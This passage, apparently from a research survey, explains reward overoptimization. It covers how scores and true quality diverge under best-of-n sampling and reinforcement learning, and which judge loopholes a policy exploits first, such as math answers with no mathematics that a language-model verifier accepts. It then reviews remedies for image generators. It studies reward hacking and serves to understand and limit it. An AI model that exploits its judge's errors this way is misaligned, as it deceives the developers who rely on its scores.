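Here the fraction is one half, so about 2.3 of the winner's score is quality and the other 2.3 is error. With a perfect judge, the winner's quality would have been 3.24. If the error had a variance of 3, the winner would score 6.5 but have a quality of only 1.6.

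Drawing more outputs improves the winner's quality slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites the standard result that the highest of N normal draws grows roughly as the square root of 2 ln N. Going from 1,000 outputs to a million raises the winner's quality only from 2.3 to 3.4. The score overstates the gain, but Gao and colleagues point out that under these assumptions more optimization always improves the output on average.

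A judge that overrates every output by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so its error doesn't affect selection. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this case to show that quality doesn't have to follow one particular curve when the judge is imperfect. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possibilities: quality may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Which of these happens depends on how large the biggest errors are and which outputs have them.

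### Rare but enormous errors

An error has a heavy tail if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose a judge's score is an output's quality plus an error, and an output scores 10. If quality and error are both normal with mean 0 and variance 1, a quality of 5 plus an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a quality of 0 plus an error of 10. Now suppose quality stays normal, but doubling the size of an error makes it only 16 times as rare. A quality of 5 is still about 270,000 times as rare as a quality of 0, so a quality of 0 plus an error of 10 becomes about 17,000 times as likely as 5 plus 5. The extreme score is then evidence of an extreme error and almost no evidence of quality.

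*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a judge's error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of outputs scoring above a threshold approaches the average for all outputs as the threshold rises. Extreme selection then yields very high scores but no real gain in quality.

A KL penalty doesn't prevent a policy from exploiting a judge's errors. Suppose the judge wrongly gives one output in a million a score of 1,000,000, and the policy learns to produce that output one time in a thousand. The average score rises by 999 points, but the KL is only about 0.006, because the probabilities of the other outputs, which still make up 99.9% of the total, have hardly changed.

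*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses best-of-n sampling when quality has an upper limit. If the judge's errors are normally distributed, quality keeps rising towards the limit as n grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially, it levels off below the limit. With heavy-tailed errors, any early gain eventually disappears. Even normally distributed errors can push quality below that of a random choice if they vary most among bad outputs.

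*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates when bad outputs catch up in this last case. Suppose right answers score higher on average than wrong ones, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. If both sets of scores are normal, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly:

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

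Suppose a judge's scores are normally distributed, and right answers score 2 points higher on average than wrong ones. If the standard deviation is 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, the highest-scoring wrong answer is expected to overtake the highest-scoring right answer at about 3,000 samples. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 2, this happens at about 7 samples.

A judge's overall accuracy is a limited predictor of such failures. When a judge picks the best of 64 outputs, its choice comes from the top 1% of its scores about half the time, but mistakes confined to that 1% barely affect its average accuracy. Gui and colleagues tested 13 learned judges on five kinds of task with verifiable answers. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of outputs by score was no worse than average. The six exceptions all involved writing code. With one of those judges, quality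 peaked when it chose between two programs. With three others, quality fell as soon as there was more than one program to choose from. Even so, overall ranking accuracy predicted these failures about as well as a measure of the top scores alone.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two language reward models and found that the scores mostly looked normally distributed. They searched for text with an unusually high score, but a policy that produced the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would have gained only 0.026 points at a KL of 13.35. Heavy tails are therefore possible, but they probably don't explain the declines that researchers had seen by then. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in those cases depended on quality, so the outputs a judge overrated most tended to be bad.

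### How quality rises and then falls

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of such an error. A generator has three possible outputs. It produces the first two 49% of the time each, with qualities of 0.9 and 0.6 and scores of 0.62 and 0.48. The third appears only 2% of the time and has a quality of 0.4, but a superficial feature raises its score to 0.64. Across the generator's ordinary output, a higher score still goes with higher quality. Best-of-n sampling with these figures gives:

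| Outputs drawn | Average score of winner | Average quality of winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With four draws, the judge mostly picks the first output over the second, as it should. With 100 draws, the third output has usually appeared, and the judge picks it. The judge is the same in both cases, and a test on a few dozen ordinary outputs might not have included the third one.

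An agent rewarded for surprise has a more direct problem with a noisy TV, because its reward is the prediction error itself.

### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of this rise and fall in 2022. Tracking quality with human votes would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions. They trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the smaller judges and scored the results with the gold-standard model.

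They measured distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the KL. For best-of-n sampling, the KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the best of 1,000 has a KL of 5.9 and a d of 2.4. The gold score R, measured from the starting model's average, followed two formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

α sets the initial gain and β sets how strongly the losses build up. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, best-of-n would gain 0.8 at a distance of 1 and peak at 1.25 at a distance of 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 samples. At a distance of 5, the gain would be zero.

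Gao and colleagues chose these formulas to fit the data and did not derive them from theory. The second fails very close to the starting model, where its slope becomes infinite. But they settled on the first using data for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Larger judges had a smaller β, so policies could be optimized against them further before quality fell. More training data also helped, although judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar gain, so a KL that is safe for one method may not be safe for another. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline mainly to extremal failure, in which the policy's outputs become unlike those the judge learned from.

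### Later tests

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate judge. It used GPT-4's choices as the gold standard.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 samples. The highest gold score rose in line with the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge. That square root grows by only 40% when M goes from 600 to 300,000, so more comparisons make a judge safer to optimize against, but with steeply diminishing returns.

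Both studies still used a model as the gold standard. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used people's ratings of summaries, translations and stories. Their formula for the gain in human ratings is A√KL + B × KL, which has the same shape as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula when B is negative. They estimated A and B from 30% of the rated items and predicted the gain on the rest better than they could with A alone. But they tested the formula only up to a KL of 0.10, which is less than the 0.19 reached by choosing the better of two outputs. Their results therefore support the start of the curve but don't show whether human ratings later fall.

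A robot's task can have a true measure of success. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) studied a planner that searches for the actions a judge scores highest. The judges were trained on human or synthetic preferences. Searching harder reduced true performance by up to 76%, while the judges still predicted 75% to 97% of held-out labels correctly. With a judge trained on human labels, the planner failed all 20 attempts to open a drawer, although the policy it started its search from had succeeded in 10 out of 10.

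### Which flaw a policy finds first

A judge may have many flaws, and a policy usually exploits only one or two. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether developers can predict which flaws it will exploit. They used GRPO to train a small language model on mathematics problems, with a language model judging whether each answer matched the known solution. Such judges sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics, and the researchers studied 14 types of these answers.

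Reinforcement learning can reward a flaw only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues multiply these two rates to get the flaw's exposure. With N answers per training step, the expected number of rewarded examples is:

N × (share of answers with the flaw) × (share of those the judge accepts)

Their runs used 256 answers per step. If 4% of answers have one flaw and the judge accepts 60% of those, the policy gets about 6 rewards per step for that flaw. If 0.3% have another flaw and the judge accepts 90% of those, it gets about 0.7. The policy should exploit the first flaw sooner, although the second fools the judge more often.

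Only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 answers contained any of the flaws, so the researchers planted them at different rates in the examples used to fine-tune it, except in three control runs. The policy came to exploit a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest acceptance rate in 6 and the highest production rate in 2. Six further runs each had only two planted flaws, one with the higher acceptance rate and the other with the higher production rate. In all six, exposure correctly predicted which flaw the policy would exploit first.

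All 12 cases occurred on hard problems. On an easy problem, most answers in a GRPO group are right, so a fake answer that fools the judge scores no higher than most of the others. On a hard problem, it may be the only answer in its group to earn a reward, so the update favors it strongly. An accepted fake had about 2.6 times as much influence on hard problems as on easy ones.

Exposure predicts only which flaw becomes common first. Another flaw that the judge accepts even more often can later replace it, as happened in several runs.

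The basic logic should apply to judges of taste when the optimizer learns from sampled outputs. OpenAI's goblins are consistent with this, because a model can't be rewarded for mentioning goblins until it mentions one. The logic applies less well to methods that follow a judge's gradient, since the gradient can point towards images the generator would hardly ever produce by chance.

Some image prompts may also be the equivalent of hard problems. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* that the highest score an image can reach differs between prompts. They argue that pushing every prompt towards the same high score encourages exploitation of the judge on prompts where good images can't reach that score. For example, if a picture of a plain doorknob deserves at most a 6, optimization can only raise its score to 9 by exploiting the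 judge's errors.

The numbers from Lyu and colleagues' experiment may not hold in other settings. They trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model for 300 steps and planted the flaws themselves. Their judges also gave yes-or-no verdicts, whereas a judge of beauty gives a graded score, so a small bias in the scores of many pictures could matter more than a few mistakes. Most importantly, they could calculate how often the judge accepted a wrong answer only because they had a separate program that identified the right ones.

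### No answer key for taste

In creative work, researchers have to use people or another judge in place of that program. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on the Reddit story votes from LitBench, and it agreed with 79% of held-out votes. They used its choices to train smaller judges, then trained story-writing models against those judges. In each round, a model wrote two stories for a prompt, the small judge picked one, and the update made stories like the winner more likely.

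The researchers rated the writers by their wins and losses in the gold judge's comparisons, as chess players are rated. One writer, trained with a judge that reasoned before choosing, peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. Such judges predicted the gold judge's choices better than judges that answered immediately, but in seven of eight matched settings, writers trained with them had lower peak ratings. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause.

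The gold judge may be wrong about which stories improved. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the top-rated version of a writer began with the same line, which anyone who read several of them would notice. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare the two kinds of writer in two settings, it preferred the writers trained with immediate answers in 42 of 80 comparisons, close to an even split.

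Disagreement between judges can be a sign that training is exploiting one judge's errors. Ba and colleagues trained an image generator against CLIP alone for 400 steps. Its CLIP score rose by 7.3%, while its scores from two judges of human preference fell by 2.8% and 4.4%. This might be exploitation, but CLIP measures how well a picture matches its text, so it may instead be a trade-off between accuracy and appeal. Judges with similar training can also miss the same errors, as several image judges did with malformed bodies.

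Gao and colleagues point out that people's votes can differ from what they want. Their experiment could not measure this deeper gap because its gold model stood in for the votes. A perfect copy of the voters would still reproduce every choice they made hastily or would later regret.

### When the audience changes

A judge that starts with no errors can become wrong without changing. For example, voters liked golden sunsets because they were rare. Suppose the judge always gives a picture 1 extra point for a sunset, but a sunset adds 1 − 2s to viewers' enjoyment of the picture, where s is the share of all pictures that have one. The bonus is right at first, when sunsets are very rare. The average benefit over all pictures is s(1 − 2s), which peaks at 0.125 when a quarter of the pictures have sunsets, falls to zero at half, and reaches −1 when all do. The judge's average bonus is s, so it rises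 steadily to 1.

This produces the same rise and fall as in Gao and colleagues' curves, but a larger judge or more of the original votes would not help, because those votes recorded how people felt when sunsets were rare. Someone who hadn't seen the other pictures might still prefer each one in a comparison, so new votes from such viewers could miss the problem too.

Readers probably tire of chatbots' stylistic habits. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical device that has become common in research papers, reviews evidence that raters and reward models favor long answers, lists, bold text and emojis, and that training on preferences can amplify such features. But that evidence concerns which of two texts a rater prefers. To measure fatigue, researchers would have to follow the same readers through hundreds of texts.

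People may also come to like what they are given, as Guo and colleagues predict for users who keep getting polished pictures. Suppose 60% of an app's users prefer vivid pictures, the app shows only vivid ones, and a year later 80% prefer them. Users may have grown used to vivid pictures, those who disliked them may have left, or fashions may have changed everywhere. In each case the judge's measured accuracy improves, which seems to confirm that it was right, and retraining on the new votes would strengthen its original bias.

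Votes collected inside the app can't distinguish between these explanations. A randomized experiment can, if some users get a different selection from the start and the researchers track those who leave. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X used this design, and seven weeks of the algorithmic feed changed some users' political opinions and whom they followed. It didn't test taste in pictures or stories, but it shows that a ranking system can alter the people whose reactions it learns from. Such an experiment still can't settle whether developers should serve people's earlier preferences or their current ones.

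## Ways to limit exploitation of a learned judge

Developers can't remove every error from a judge of beauty, so they try to keep the generator from exploiting the errors that remain. They can limit how much training changes the generator, change how a score becomes a reward, add judges that detect known failures, or train toward a more specific taste. Each remedy has drawbacks. Researchers tend to measure success with other learned judges, which may share the errors of the judge used in training. Only a few have asked people to compare the pictures.

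### How strong a KL penalty should be

The standard brake is the KL penalty, whose strength is β. For any judge and any β, one formula gives the policy with the best balance of score and penalty:

p*(x) = π_ref(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here π_ref(x) is an image's probability under the starting model, r(x) is its score, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two images start out equally likely and one scores 1 point higher. The higher-scoring image becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1.

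The method in *PRDP* trains a generator towards this formula using pairs of images for the same prompt. In one experiment, the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to raise the LAION predictor's score on 45 animal prompts, with 250 rounds of 512 images. They compared three penalty strengths with DDPO, which had no penalty, and checked the results with two judges they had not used in training. (Their values of β are on a different scale from the example above, because their code averages over the denoising steps.)

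| Training | LAION score | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.49 | 0.2836 | 0.2155 |
| DDPO, no penalty | 9.52 | 0.2629 | 0.1989 |
| β = 0.1 | 9.70 | 0.2647 | 0.2038 |
| β = 1 | 8.62 | 0.2794 | 0.2199 |
| β = 10 | 7.45 | 0.2841 | 0.2212 |

With no penalty or the weakest one, the generator ignored the prompt and made similar images for every animal. The strongest penalty prevented this but cut the gain in the LAION score by more than half. A developer who looked only at the LAION score would have chosen the weakest penalty, so the second and third judges were needed to find a good setting. Their scores indicate that the strongest penalty avoided damage, but the HPSv2 score was only 0.0005 higher than the untrained generator's, which is little evidence that the pictures improved. The researchers did not ask people to compare the pictures.

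### Penalizing only suspicious images

An ordinary KL penalty also discourages the model from producing images that deserve their high scores. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the penalty only to the roughly 10% of images in each batch whose scores look least trustworthy. To find them, it compares the training reward with two other judges, the LAION predictor and ImageReward. It treats disagreement between models, which Pathak and colleagues' curious agents sought out, as a sign that a score may be unreliable. If an image beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 30% and 40% according to the other judges, its suspicion score is 0.95 minus the average of 0.30 and 0.40, or 0.60.

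The researchers also replace the reference model with a copy of the current policy whenever the KL divergence between them passes a threshold, or after 100 updates at the latest. Otherwise, the penalty can grow until learning stops, because the policy moves away from the reference as it improves.

The main experiments used rewards that a program can check, such as whether a picture contains the requested words. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 training steps with GenEval, a reward that checks objects, counts, colors and positions. The training did not use HPSv3. Variety is the average difference between images generated from the same prompt.

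| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| Selective penalty, refreshed reference | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| The same, with a bonus for variety | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

With the selective penalty, the generator learned as much as it did with no penalty and lost less quality. But its pictures still scored lower on HPSv3 than the untrained generator's, whereas training with the ordinary penalty raised the score.

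An ordinary penalty can prevent useful improvement. In a counting test, He and colleagues trained generators on prompts for one to nine objects, then asked for ten. The starting model succeeded 1% of the time. Training raised this to 9% with a strong ordinary penalty, 28% with no penalty and 38% with the full new method.

The selective penalty works only if the other judges disagree with the training reward. If all three overrate a picture of a person with an extra arm, nothing flags it. Refreshing the reference also weakens the link to the original model. The reference changes about 20 times or more over 2,000 steps, so the policy's small moves can add up to a large drift.

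The test closest to a judgment of taste used HPSv2 as the reward for another generator, FLUX.1-dev. The generator learned faster with the new method than with an ordinary penalty, and its images scored better with other judges. All these evaluations relied on learned judges and automatic measures, and two of the judges had also helped decide which images to penalize.

### Protecting variety

A reward for variety has to compare several pictures. Clark and colleagues added such a reward to the aesthetic score, so the generator could make up for less beautiful pictures by making them more different from each other.

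He and colleagues multiply an image's advantage by a measure of how unusual the image is, instead of adding the two. A vision model turns each image in a group into a list of numbers, and the measure is the distance to the most similar other image. If two images have the same above-average score, one that is twice as far from its nearest neighbor gets twice the advantage. The optimizer applies the multiplier only to images that score above their group's average, so the generator can't earn a reward by producing something strange and bad.

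In the GenEval experiment, this raised variety from 19.98 to 24.95, above the starting model's level. With another training method, DiffusionNFT, variety fell from 21.84 to 14.57 with the bonus and to 11.78 with neither the bonus nor a penalty. The researchers measured variety with the same vision model that supplied the bonus, so the generator may have learned partly to produce differences that this model detects.

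### Rewarding wins instead of scores

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes two failures in training FLUX.1-dev to GRPO's tendency to amplify tiny score differences. With HPSv2 as the judge, image quality collapsed after about 160 steps and the images became severely oversaturated. With UnifiedReward, a language model that scores images, they became unnaturally dark. The scores kept rising in both cases.

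Their method replaces each image's score with its win rate. A judge compares every pair of images in a group, and the reward is:

win rate = (number of other images it beats) / (group size − 1)

If the judge ranks a group of four images consistently, their win rates are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. An image gets no extra reward for winning by a wider margin, which removes one incentive to exaggerate whatever the judge likes. However, four nearly identical images get the same win rates as four very different ones if the judge ranks them consistently, so small differences can still produce large updates. Win rates help most when the judge can reliably tell which of two similar images is better.

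Wang and colleagues separated the effect of win rates from the effect of a new judge by keeping UnifiedReward's scores but converting them into win rates. This greatly reduced the darkening. On UniGenBench, a test of how well pictures follow detailed prompts, the untrained generator got 61.3. Training on UnifiedReward's scores raised this to 63.6, and training on win rates from the same scores raised it to 64.3. Training with a judge that compared two images directly raised it to 69.5. Wang and colleagues conclude that relative comparison is the main source of stability. The pictures support this, but most of the gain on the benchmark came with the new judge.

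Comparing pairs takes more computing time. For a group of eight images, which contains 28 pairs, the time spent on rewards in each training step rose from 3 seconds to 7, and for 16 images from 5 seconds to 22. The method tolerated some errors by the judge. Reversing 10% of the judge's choices at random lowered the UniGenBench score only to 67.9.

Learned judges rated picture quality, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro graded UniGenBench. Five people checked a sample of 400 of Gemini's verdicts, and the majority agreed with Gemini on 83%. But those verdicts concerned whether a picture met a stated requirement, and nobody asked people which generator made better-looking pictures.

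### Discounting fragile scores

Image classifiers can make a wrong decision after a change too small for a person to notice. Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, argue that generators exploit judges in a similar way, by finding images whose high scores depend on tiny details. They therefore reward an image for the lowest score within a small distance of it:

flattened reward = minimum of r(x + ε), for all changes ε smaller than ρ

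Suppose one picture scores 9, but an invisible change would lower its score to 5. Another scores 7, and no change of that size would take it below 6.5. Ordinary training favors the first picture, while the flattened reward favors the second. Checking every change would take too long, so the researchers use the judge's gradient to take one small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. They do the same with the generator's weights, and train the generator to score well despite both changes.

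The method doesn't require a new judge, but it does need access to the judge's gradient and extra computation at every update. Kim and Sim added it to several training methods that follow the gradient, with HPSv2 as the judge. The largest improvement was with AlignProp and Stable Diffusion 1.5. On prompts from HPSv2's own test set, ordinary training lowered the PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21, while the modified training raised it to 21.53. The training judge's score was also higher, at 32.0 compared with 24.9 for ordinary training, so the change improved both measures, unlike a stronger KL penalty. With ReFL the gain in PickScore was much smaller, from 21.96 to 22.13.

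To support their explanation, the researchers measured how far scores fell after a small change during one kind of training. Larger drops went with lower ratings from other judges, with correlations of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. But both quantities changed during training, so the correlation doesn't establish that fragile scores caused the lower ratings. The approach also seems less suited to broad preferences. If a judge gives saturated colors high scores, a garish picture will probably keep its high score after any small change.

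Kim and Sim evaluated mainly with learned judges and added a study with 17 people. PickScore and HPSv2 may share errors because both build on CLIP.

### Training a judge on known flaws

Hong and colleagues found that existing judges often missed extra limbs and distorted objects, so they built ArtifactReward to detect these flaws. They used an existing language model that accepts images and changed only its instructions. They started with a simple question about unrealistic flaws and tested it on about 200 labeled images. A program then repeatedly had a model review the judge's mistakes and rewrite the question, and kept the versions that worked best. The final instructions mention lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tell the judge to ignore deliberate surrealism. The score is the probability that the judge answers "no" when asked whether the picture has flaws.

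ArtifactReward gave the clean picture the higher score in 161 of 202 pairs and tied on two, an accuracy of 80%. ImageReward, the best existing judge on this test, was 68% accurate. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings of the smaller Janus-Pro model when the researchers added ArtifactReward to each of their earlier rewards.

| Original reward | Realism without | Realism with | Aesthetics without | Aesthetics with |
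|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GDino | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

Realism rose in every case. In the larger model trained with HPS, adding ArtifactReward raised it from 0.47 to 0.66. In the smaller model, aesthetic ratings fell only when HPS was part of the reward. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less exaggerated color. If they are right, the earlier ratings were partly inflated by garish color that ArtifactReward helped prevent, and the lower ratings may not mean the images are less attractive.

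People labeled the flawed and clean pictures, but models graded the results of training. ArtifactReward still chose the wrong picture in 39 pairs. Once it becomes part of the reward, a generator can learn to make the kinds of flaws that ArtifactReward misses.

### Turning preferences into a checklist

A single score doesn't show a developer why one picture beat another. *AutoRubric-T2I* replaces it with a list of written criteria, or rubric, learned from only 256 human choices. A language model looks at each pair of pictures, explains why the person might have preferred one, and turns the explanation into rules that could apply to other pictures. Another model estimates the probability that a picture satisfies each rule. The final score is:

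score = Σ w_j × P(the picture satisfies rule j)

The researchers fit the weights w_j so that the scores match the human choices, and add a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful rules to zero. They keep only positive weights, because otherwise a picture could lose points for satisfying a rule. They look for pairs that the rubric still ranks wrongly, generate new rules from those pairs, and repeat the process.

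On MMRB2, a collection of comparisons unlike those used to write the rules, the rubric agreed with people 62.5% of the time, compared with 59.4% for HPSv3. HPSv3 did much better on its own test set, 74.0% to 63.9%. The rubric needs far less human data, but a judge trained on many votes still predicts similar votes better.

The rubric's advantage was clearer when the researchers used both judges to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. On short prompts from an expanded version of UniGenBench, the score fell from 61.0 to 58.8 with HPSv3 but rose to 62.7 with the rubric. For example, when one prompt asked only for a chef's hat behind a snowball, the generator trained with HPSv3 added a person, but the one trained with the rubric did not.

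In the same experiment, 30 people saw four pictures for each of 20 prompts and chose the best one. The pictures came from the original generator and from versions trained with an ordinary judge, a simpler rubric and the new rubric. People chose the picture from the new-rubric version 44.8% of the time, where chance would give 25%. The reported margin of error, about 4 percentage points, is close to what 600 independent votes would give. But the 30 votes on each prompt were about the same four pictures, so the uncertainty about other prompts is larger.

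### Combining votes, checklists and vetoes

Ban and colleagues combined a judge trained on Arena votes with checklists written for each prompt. The first checklist tests whether everything the user requested is present and averages 18 questions per prompt. If the picture contains no cat, for example, a question about the cat's color automatically counts as failed.

A generator can exploit this checklist too, by making each requested thing too obvious. One prompt asked for children's toys that appeared only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A generator trained on votes and this checklist also put a solid wooden horse on the table. The second checklist therefore penalizes additions, but only when the prompt leaves little room for them. If the prompt is a country road in an Impressionist style, adding flowers is reasonable.

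The researchers then examined 205 failures of the resulting generator and found two habits the judges had not prevented. It added garbled text, and it made pictures look like photographs when the user had asked for another style. They wrote a detector for each. When a detector finds a violation, it cancels any above-average reward from the preference judge:

new preference reward = old reward − max(old reward, 0)

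The veto changes a reward of 1.5 to 0 and leaves one of −0.5 unchanged. The generator gets no extra reward for passing the detector, so training doesn't favor outputs merely because they pass. When the researchers rewarded passing instead, the trained generator beat the original in 52.6% of Gemini's comparisons, compared with 63.5% under the veto.

The table shows how often two language models preferred pictures from each trained version of FLUX.2-dev to those of the original.

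| Reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| First checklist only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Votes and first checklist | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Votes and both checklists | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| The same, with vetoes | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the last two generators' weights | 66.0% | 57.2% |

Votes and the first checklist worked well together, but neither was enough alone. The vetoes hardly changed the overall win rate, but they did change which prompts the generator failed on. The version without vetoes clearly lost on 204 prompts and the version with them on 234, with only 92 prompts in common. This may explain why averaging the two generators' weights helped.

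Training the judge on more votes also helped, but with diminishing returns. With both checklists in use, a judge trained on 100,000 votes led to a 60.7% win rate, and one trained on more than 5 million led to 64.2%.

The researchers then entered their generators in Arena's live, blind comparisons. FLUX.2-dev's rating rose from 1,133 to 1,190 with votes and both checklists, and to 1,202 with the final averaged version. On the usual Elo scale, the total gain of 69 points means winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the original. Ideogram 4, trained without vetoes, rose from 1,204 to 1,224, which means winning about 53% of comparisons with its original.

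These new votes are the best human evidence for any method in this section. If the generator had only exploited the judge's errors, people would have had no reason to prefer its pictures. The votes do not show that the vetoes helped, because the last 12 points of FLUX.2-dev's gain came from vetoes and averaging together and are within the margin of error. Arena voters also supplied the training data, so the test shows that the method pleases this audience in single comparisons. None of the rewards measures variety, and voters who see two pictures at a time would struggle to notice a loss of variety.

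The recipe requires developers to write checklists for thousands of prompts, run extra models during training and inspect the failures by hand. They can write detectors only for failures they have noticed.

### Aiming at a narrower taste

All the methods so far try to optimize more faithfully for a given judge's target. But if the judge represents an average of conflicting tastes, a better optimizer may produce pictures that nobody loves. Suppose half the audience rates a stark picture 9 and an ornate one 2, and the other half does the reverse. Both pictures average 5.5, so a bland compromise that everyone rates 6 beats them, even though everyone prefers one of the other two.

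Krea's developers avoided this by tuning Flux Krea to their own taste. A small group can agree on what it wants and reject polished pictures that a larger group of voters might accept, but people who don't share the group's taste may like the results less. Flux Krea did well on Guo and colleagues' prompts for unattractive effects, which suggests that tuning a generator to one group's taste doesn't have to make it less responsive to prompts. But the generators in those tests also differed in other ways, and the tests measured whether pictures followed the prompt, not whether people outside Krea preferred them.

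A narrower target doesn't correct a judge's errors either. A generator can still exaggerate the features that the judge associates with the chosen style, no matter who chose it. But developers who set the taste themselves can look at the new pictures and check whether the judge's scores still match their taste.

Personal judges give each user a different target, much as Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let people set the values that ranked their feeds. They avoid averaging people's tastes, but one person supplies few votes, so the judge relies heavily on what it learned from other people. Testing it on choices the user has already made shows how well it predicts that person's taste in existing pictures. Developers would have to show the same user the pictures it helped to produce, and keep asking for their votes as the novelty wears off, to find out whether it can withstand optimization.
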